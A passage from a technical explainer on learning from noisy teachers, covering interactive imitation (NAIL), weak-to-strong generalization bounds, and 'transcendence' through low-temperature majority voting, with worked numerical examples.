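The tested versions also omit the correction for known noise and train the student toward the noisy teacher's probabilities. If the right token is still the most probable, picking the top token removes the noise anyway. The experiments therefore test the benefit of querying the teacher on the learner's own states, but not the correction formula.

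The first test was the addition task in which cloning had learned nothing. The teacher's noise rate was again 0.2, and its answers became random after the first wrong total. A student that has learned the first ten totals and picks the most probable digit writes all ten correctly, so the teacher gives it a useful answer for the eleventh. A student that samples from the teacher's noisy probabilities gets ten totals right only about 15% of the time, and thirty 0.4%. Both NAIL versions reached perfect accuracy, while both sampling versions failed to learn the task.

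Further runs varied the number of terms from 3 to 31 and the noise rate from 0 to 0.2. The NAIL versions stayed reliable across almost all of these settings, while cloning got worse as clean demonstrations became rare. Reversing the KL divergence changed the speed of learning but not the final accuracy.

The rule that one wrong total makes all later answers random is a deliberate worst case. It applies to the student's own sampling errors as well as the teacher's noise, so one of the sampling versions stayed near chance even with a noise rate of zero. Picking the top token should have a smaller advantage when the teacher can recover from a student's mistake.

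Before training, the student solved 9.09% of the GSM-8K problems. With the teacher at temperature 4, cloning and both sampling versions reduced this to zero, while both NAIL versions raised it. With the same teacher at temperature 1, all the interactive methods did much better than cloning, and the best two reached about 40%. One of those two used sampling, so always picking the top token mattered mainly when the teacher was noisy.

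The theory does not strictly cover this test, because sampling at a high temperature is not a fixed mixture of good and bad choices and the student is smaller than its teacher. Each interactive run also took about 24 hours, compared with 3 for cloning, although the paper attributes the difference to an inefficient setup. With a human expert, the more basic problem is that someone has to be available to answer throughout training.

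## Can the learner end closer to the expert than its demonstrations are?

A learner can end closer to the expert than its demonstrations are, even without information about their noise. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one estimate to the next, and a restricted policy class can leave out errors it cannot represent. Neither removes a mistake that all the demonstrators share and the learner can copy.

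### Errors that cancel and errors that stay

By the bias-variance decomposition for mirror descent, the fixed point π* is closer to the expert than the estimates are on average, by exactly their variance. How much this helps depends on the kind of error. Take the driver who turns left 80% of the time, and suppose the estimates of the driver's log-odds are wrong in one of three ways. Under the KL divergence, the results are:

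| Error in the log-odds | Estimates | Fixed point | Average divergence of the estimates | Divergence of the fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 with equal chance | 0.916 or 0.595 | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0 |
| −1 every time | 0.595 | 0.595 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| 0 or −2 with equal chance | 0.800 or 0.351 | 0.595 | 0.212 | 0.095 |

In the first row, the errors are independent and cancel completely. In the second row, every estimate has the same error, so averaging does not help. The third row combines a shared error of −1 with an independent error of +1 or −1. The fixed point is less than half as far from the driver as the average estimate, but half the estimates are exactly right. The decomposition compares the learner with the average estimate, so the best estimate may still be closer to the driver than the learner is.

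The first row explains why small steps brought the learner so close to the expert in the Gaussian test by Han and colleagues, where the estimates fluctuated around the expert. Real demonstrators usually fall somewhere between the first two rows. If the log-odds errors of n demonstrators each have variance σ², and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n). At a correlation of 0.2, averaging a hundred demonstrators leaves about 21% of the variance, slightly more than averaging five independent ones would.

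### A student that disagrees with its teacher

The same geometry appears in *weak-to-strong generalization*, where a capable model learns from a weaker model's labels and outperforms it. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from the much weaker GPT-2. On many tasks, GPT-4 made fewer mistakes than GPT-2, but more than it would have made with correct labels. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) explains such gains with a triangle.

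The triangle's corners are the target (the correct answers), the teacher's labels and the trained student. The student can represent only a certain class of functions. This class contains the target and is convex, so it contains every mixture of two of its members. Training moves the student to the function in the class nearest to the teacher's labels.

The angle at the student's corner then cannot be acute. If it were, a short step from the student toward the target would bring the student closer to the teacher. Convexity guarantees that the step stays inside the class, so the student could not have been at the nearest point. With a right or obtuse angle there, the squared length of the opposite side is at least the sum of the other two squares:

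teacher's error ≥ student's error + misfit.

The student's gain over the teacher is at least as large as the *misfit*, which is the squared distance between the two.

Suppose the target is at (0, 0), the teacher is at (3, 4), and the student can represent any point on the horizontal axis. The student settles at (3, 0). The teacher's squared error is 25, the student's is 9, and the gain of 16 equals the misfit. If the student can represent only points from 0 to 2 on that axis, it settles at (2, 0), where the misfit is 17 and the gain is 21. In both cases the student drops the vertical error because it cannot represent it, but copies as much of the horizontal error as its class allows.

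Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend this argument to all Bregman divergences. The student comes first in the misfit, which is also the order that Han and colleagues use, so the result applies to mirror-descent imitation with a convex policy class that contains the expert. Let m be the dual mean of the estimates and π* the policy in the class closest to it. Combining the triangle with the decomposition gives

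E[D_Ω(π_E‖π̄)] ≥ D_Ω(π_E‖π*) + D_Ω(π*‖m) + E[D_Ω(m‖π̄)].

The last two terms add up to the learner's lowest expected training cost. So under these conditions, a learner that settles at π* is at least that much closer to the expert than its average estimate is.

### When disagreement is a loss

A large misfit is a sign that the student has improved on its teacher only if the student's class contains the target. Suppose the teacher gives the driver a 90% chance of turning left, and the student can represent at most 75%. The student settles at 75%, with a misfit of 0.092 in KL divergence. If the driver's true rate is 70%, the student's error is 0.006, compared with 0.154 for the teacher. If the true rate is 90%, the teacher has no error and the student's is 0.072. The labels, the student and the misfit are the same in both cases, so the misfit alone cannot show whether the student has improved.

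Charikar and colleagues demonstrated this reversal by swapping the two models. When the stronger network supplied the labels, the misfit measured how much accuracy the student lost. The larger network was not always the stronger one. After pretraining on 5 tasks with 250 examples each, instead of 10 tasks with 2,000 each, an eight-layer network learned a worse representation of the data than a two-layer one, and it lost accuracy when used as the student.

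It also matters whether the student's set of policies is convex. Suppose the driver turns left 80% of the time, the teacher's estimate is 45%, and the student can represent only two policies, 80% and 20%. Under the KL divergence, 20% is closer to the teacher, so the student chooses it. Its error is 0.83, more than three times the teacher's 0.26. If the student could also represent every mixture of the two policies, it would copy the teacher's 45% and have the same error of 0.26. The theorem guarantees no improvement over the teacher in that case, because the student matches the teacher exactly.

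Ordinary classifiers do not satisfy the convexity condition, because a mixture of two softmax policies is generally not a softmax policy of the same form. Mulgund and Pabbaraju instead train a weighted mixture of k classifiers on top of the student's existing representation, which leaves an error term in the guarantee that shrinks as 1/√k. They also have to minimize the KL divergence with the student as its first argument, whereas standard training uses the labels as the first argument. The guarantee covers loss but not accuracy. A student that raises the probability of the correct turn from 30% to 45% has a lower loss, but its most probable turn can still be wrong.

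In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's language tests, GPT-2 supervised three larger models from the same family on four datasets, with k = 100. Every student had a lower loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. But the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit, contrary to the inequality. They attribute much of this shortfall to targets outside the students' class, since even students trained on correct labels made errors. When they used the best student trained on correct labels as the target, the results followed the theory more closely.

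The inequality can still help an engineer choose a teacher. On a task of predicting a property of molecules, Charikar and colleagues subtracted each teacher's misfit from its error and picked the teacher with the lowest result. That teacher's student had the lowest true error of the eight students compared. Its error was 1.07, though, which is above the maximum of 0.90 that the inequality gives without its error terms.

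### Averaging over the possible teachers

Xu and colleagues remove both the convexity condition and the requirement that the class contain the target. Instead of projecting one teacher onto the student's class, they treat the teacher and the student as random results of training and apply the Bregman decomposition to the pair. Their inequality is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + residual,

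where every term except the residual is an average over training runs.

The residual depends on the dual mean of all the teachers that could have led to the same trained student, weighted by their probability. It equals the student's typical distance from the target multiplied by the student's typical distance from this dual mean in dual coordinates. If the student matches the dual mean, the residual is zero and the gain equals the misfit. Mirror descent does the same averaging over time, but here one student has to represent many possible teachers at once.

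The residual therefore now contains the conditions, and it can be large. In the example with only two available policies, the residual is about 0.76, more than five times the misfit, so the inequality allows the student's large error.

Xu and colleagues give a regression example in which the residual vanishes. The teacher's weights vary randomly around a mean with variance B, and the student sees n labels for d-dimensional inputs, with n smaller than d. As the problem grows and the student becomes much larger than the teacher, the gain approaches B(1 − n/d). If n is half of d, the student avoids half of the teacher's random error. The setup is favorable because the length of the teacher's mean weights stays bounded as d grows. Their contribution to the predictions becomes negligible next to the noise, so a student that misses some directions loses almost no signal.

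Having too few labels also hurts when the signal matters. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear student and teacher with the same function class and training rule. The student outperforms the teacher only with a moderate number of teacher labels, because it learns too little from fewer and copies the teacher's noise if given more. Training time can have a similar effect. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that with abundant data a student corrects its teacher's labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

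The gain can be large. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyzes a simplified neural network in which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Reducing the teacher's error to a tenth therefore reduces the student's to a hundredth. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

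Xu and colleagues approximated the average over possible teachers by training several weak models on separate parts of the data and combining their predictions with a dual mean. Students of the combined teachers had a lower test loss than students of single teachers, mainly because of lower variance. On the sentiment dataset they analyzed in detail, however, bias made up most of the loss, so most of the error remained after combining teachers.

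### Majority votes at low temperature

A model trained on many fallible people can sometimes outperform every one of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove that this cannot happen with ordinary sampling if all the demonstrators face the same situations equally often. The learned policy is then the average of theirs, so its expected reward is the average of their rewards and cannot exceed the best. Lowering the temperature can let the model beat the best demonstrator, because it concentrates probability on the most common action, as a majority vote would.

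Suppose ten drivers follow the same route through ten junctions, and each always takes a wrong turn at one junction, a different one for each driver. After a wrong turn, the driver loses a minute and returns to the route. In the log of their trips, the turn at every junction is correct 90% of the time. A learner that samples turns at the logged frequencies is also right 90% of the time, like each driver, while one that always takes the most common turn makes no mistakes.

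But the vote at each junction includes only the drivers who reach it. If a wrong turn ended the trip, and the first driver failed at the first junction, the second at the second and so on, only the tenth driver would reach the tenth junction. That driver always turns the wrong way there, so the most common turn logged at that junction would be wrong.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training language models on online chess games, limiting each model to players below a maximum rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at about 1,500. For the model trained on players rated up to 1,000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning from a position by only about two percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote was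 removing occasional blunders.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not outperform them. In a later 200-game match reported in *CHSM8* (2026), it played about 363 points below an opponent rated 1,837, which would put it at roughly 1,470, although the two studies' rating scales may differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players' moves are less diverse, so there are fewer independent errors to cancel out. They found less variety in the moves of higher-rated groups, but could measure it only in positions that came up often. Most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so the model cannot literally take a vote among players' moves there and has to generalize from similar positions.

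*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the voting explanation, using invented facts to control each simulated expert's errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but only about 20% at temperature 1. On a typical question, only about 20 experts gave the correct answer, but it still got the most votes because the other 80 split theirs among many wrong answers.

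When the expert acts randomly, as the 80% driver does, a low-temperature learner might earn a higher return. But it would never turn right, so it would be farther from the driver's policy than the demonstrations are.

### When most demonstrators make the same mistake

A vote also amplifies shared errors. Suppose that at one junction only four of the ten drivers know the correct turn, and the other six all make the same wrong one. The table compares this junction with one where nine of the ten are right:

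| Temperature | Correct turns where nine of ten are right | Correct turns where four of ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 1.7% |

The same change that removes the rare mistake makes the common one almost certain. If most junctions are like the first kind, the learner's average accuracy can still rise, so the common mistake is easy to miss in an overall score.

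According to Abreu and colleagues, the learner can avoid this problem if the people who know a situation supply most of the data on it. If the four drivers who know the difficult junction each pass it three times as often as each of the other six, they contribute 12 of every 18 records there, and the most common turn is correct. In experiments where each simulated expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts, the model reached near-perfect accuracy with enough experts, as long as they wrote mostly about what they knew.

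This kind of selection can work even at temperature 1, because the demonstrators no longer face the same situations equally often. Suppose two drivers are each right 95% of the time in their own half of town and 50% of the time in the other half. If the local driver supplies 90% of the log for each half, the learner is right 90.5% of the time everywhere, while each driver averages 72.5% over the whole town. If the other driver supplied 90% of each log instead, the learner would be right only 54.5% of the time.

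Shared mistakes also limit weak-to-strong training. *Trust Functions* (2026) cites earlier theory that students inherit their teachers' systematic errors unless the structure of the data allows correction. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much teachers' and students' mistakes overlapped beyond the chance overlap expected from their accuracies. Across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, students averaged 75.1% accuracy before training and their teachers averaged 79.2%. After training on the teachers' labels, the students reached 82.5%.

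Students gained less on tasks where their mistakes overlapped more with the teacher's, with a correlation of −0.85. The correlation weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between teacher and student, so part of it reflects that gap. They did not vary the overlap experimentally, so they do not claim that it caused the smaller gains.

They also compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, even when different developers had built the models. If a student learns from several such models, their agreement on a label is weaker evidence that it is correct than agreement among the same number of teachers with independent mistakes.
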